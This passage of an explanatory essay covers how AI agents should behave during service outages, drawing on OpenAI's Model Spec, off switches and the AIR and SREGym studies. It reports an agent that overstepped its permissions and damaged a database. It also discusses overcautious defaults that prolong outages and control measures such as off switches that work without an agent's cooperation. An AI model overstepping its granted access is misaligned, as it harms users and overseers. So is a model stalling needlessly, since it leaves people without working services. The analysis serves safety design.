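Most of these rules favor caution, but Waymo's cars blocked streets by being cautious. Delay can also prolong a software outage, because a backlog may keep growing while responders wait to be certain.

OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to default to inaction in the rare case that two of the spec's highest-ranking rules conflict. That suits a model that answers questions, since declining usually leaves things as they were. It is sometimes a bad rule for an agent, because stopping halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable in both places.

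Operators should therefore choose a safe default for each setting before an outage. These are some plausible choices:

| Setting | What the agent does if nobody answers in time | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Says that the cause is unknown and passes the complaint on | The customer still can't use the service |
| Coding work near live data | Leaves the data alone and stops at a point where the system still works | The task is unfinished |
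| A driverless car at a dark signal | Crosses if the way is clearly safe, and otherwise pulls over out of traffic | Some risk of a crash, or a stranded passenger |
| An overloaded online service | Takes one step that engineers have approved and can reverse, such as limiting new requests | The service turns some customers away |

A default needs a time limit as well, because the safe option may disappear, as pulling over does once the streets are full.

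Even a capable agent may lack the facts it needs to improve on a rule written months earlier. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses AI assistants in general, notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe at the time and rarely knows which safeguards exist outside the conversation. An outage makes this worse by cutting the agent off from information and from the people who could provide it. Writing the rule in advance also lets an operator consult those who would bear the risk, such as a fire department.

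OpenAI also accepts that explicit rules can't cover everything that matters. An agent should follow a default unless it has a good reason not to. If a firefighter waves a car out of the way, the car should move.

### What operators must supply

An agent can follow these rules only if the company that runs it has made that possible. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a hypothetical assistant that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when its user wants supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. Several parties, including the model's developer, could have prevented the purchase. Similarly, several parties can prevent an agent from making an outage worse.

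During an outage, an agent first needs a status feed it can trust. The feed should run on separate infrastructure so that it doesn't fail along with the service, and each entry should have a timestamp so that the agent can recognize old information. Operators also have to protect the feed, because anyone who could post a false blackout notice could stop a fleet of taxis.

Operators of many agents need a way to instruct all of them at once, as Waymo now has for blackouts. A mistaken instruction would also reach every agent at once, so operators should test instructions on a few agents first when there is time.

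AWS's engineers had an off switch for their automatic failover. An off switch for an AI agent also has to stop any agents to which it has delegated work. It should work without the agent's cooperation, for instance by canceling the agent's access to the systems it is changing. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a further safeguard, a timer after which a model must stop until someone confirms what it may do next. Stopping an agent in the middle of a repair is risky too, which is another reason for the agent to record each change and how to reverse it.

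Backups should be somewhere the agent's credentials can't reach, unlike the ones PocketOS relied on, and preferably with a different provider. Somebody should also practice restoring them.

Agents that ask for help need people to answer, even when they all ask at once, as in the San Francisco blackout. An operator can pay for staff who are idle most of the time, train employees from other departments to help in an emergency, or have agents ask fewer questions. The last option is usually the cheapest, but agents then make more decisions alone.

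Asking fewer questions also helps on ordinary days. OpenAI warns that people who must confirm too many trivial steps may get into the habit of approving everything. An engineer who has clicked "yes" forty times is unlikely to read the forty-first request carefully, even if approving it would delete a live database.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's Model Spec requires a model and its user to share a clear understanding of what the model may do, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. It suggests recording this in a form that software can enforce, with fields for the permitted tools, a cutoff time and the maximum cost. If the task turns out to need more than they agreed, the model must always ask, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest.

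Under these rules, PocketOS's agent should have reported the mismatched credential and asked before touching the disk. (That agent ran on an Anthropic model, so OpenAI's document did not apply to it.) The rule against exceptions is the most likely to prolong an outage, because an agent that has correctly identified a fault just outside its permitted area must wait, even if the repair is obvious. This delay is reasonable when agents misdiagnose faults as often as they did in SREGym, but operators can shorten it by approving a few emergency repairs in advance.

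The passages on permissions and side effects don't mention outages or retries. OpenAI explains that a model should balance caution about side effects against finishing the task quickly and well, but the passages leave open how to weigh the two. Speed matters much more than usual when a service is down. The repair threshold is one way to strike that balance, if the operator can roughly estimate the numbers it requires.

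OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target, which its models don't yet fully meet. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several models on 596 short conversations, each written to check one part of the document. An AI grader found that GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. The conversations were simple and everyday, and the published test covers only text. OpenAI uses other, internal tests to measure how its models behave as agents. The public scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a model with access to a live database would back it up before changing it.

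### Repairs that people write in advance

In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested a different approach, in which developers write rules in advance for what an agent should do after it has caused harm. Each rule specifies a tool, a harmful condition to check for after the agent uses that tool, and a repair. In one example, a simulated household robot pours coffee onto a television that is on. The rule requires it to turn the television off and then clean up the spill. AIR then ends the original task and has the agent write a new rule that blocks similar plans.

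The agents all used OpenAI's GPT-5. The household robot caused 143 incidents, and AIR detected every one. A web-browsing agent caused 47, of which AIR detected 44 and repaired 43. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent failed most of its safe tasks for other reasons.

In one comparison, agents succeeded less often when they had to devise their own repairs than when they followed written ones. The household robot's success rate was 81.0 percent with its own repairs and 92.3 percent with written repairs. For the browser agent, the rates were 76.6 and 97.7 percent. Written repairs also took about a quarter less time. These results support deciding on a response before an outage instead of leaving the agent to improvise.

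The support is indirect, because Xiao and colleagues studied harm that the agents themselves had caused, often after the researchers gave them risky instructions. The developers also knew which kinds of incident to expect when they wrote the rules. Nobody had written a procedure for the collapse of AWS's lease manager, and an agent facing an equally new failure would have to improvise or call a person.

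AIR also checks for harm only after an action, which is too late for some actions. In 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, including deleting sensitive files or posting them online, there was no repair to attempt. When Xiao and colleagues had a language model write the rules, it sometimes proposed impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. The new rules that AIR generates are meant to address harm that can't be repaired. When the researchers ran the same 100 coding tasks again, incidents fell from 54 to 6, and then to none in a third round. But the new rules protect only later users, not the one who has already lost a file.

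The checks lengthened safe household tasks from 27 to 40 seconds on average. That delay would matter little in a long outage but a great deal in a process that fails within seconds.

### Which rules researchers have tested

The evidence for the six rules is uneven:

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Check whether the fault lies elsewhere | SREGym's agents did badly when the fault was outside the application, but the researchers did not test an instruction to check |
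| Limit retries | Well established for ordinary programs; little evidence about retries that an agent chooses to make |
| Read before changing | Common in practice; no controlled comparison on a live service |
| Make only changes it can undo | STRATUS tested it on broken systems, with good results on two benchmarks and mixed results on a third |
| Report once, to someone who can act | Amazon's triage agents share a record of reports, but the company gives no figures on the effect |
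| Say what it does not know | CloudIR-Bench measured how rarely models do this, but not a way to make them do it more |

To test a rule properly, researchers could give the same agent the same faults with and without the rule. They would need to include faults for which waiting is the wrong response, such as a cascade that a quick, reversible step would stop. Otherwise, an agent that never intervened would score best.
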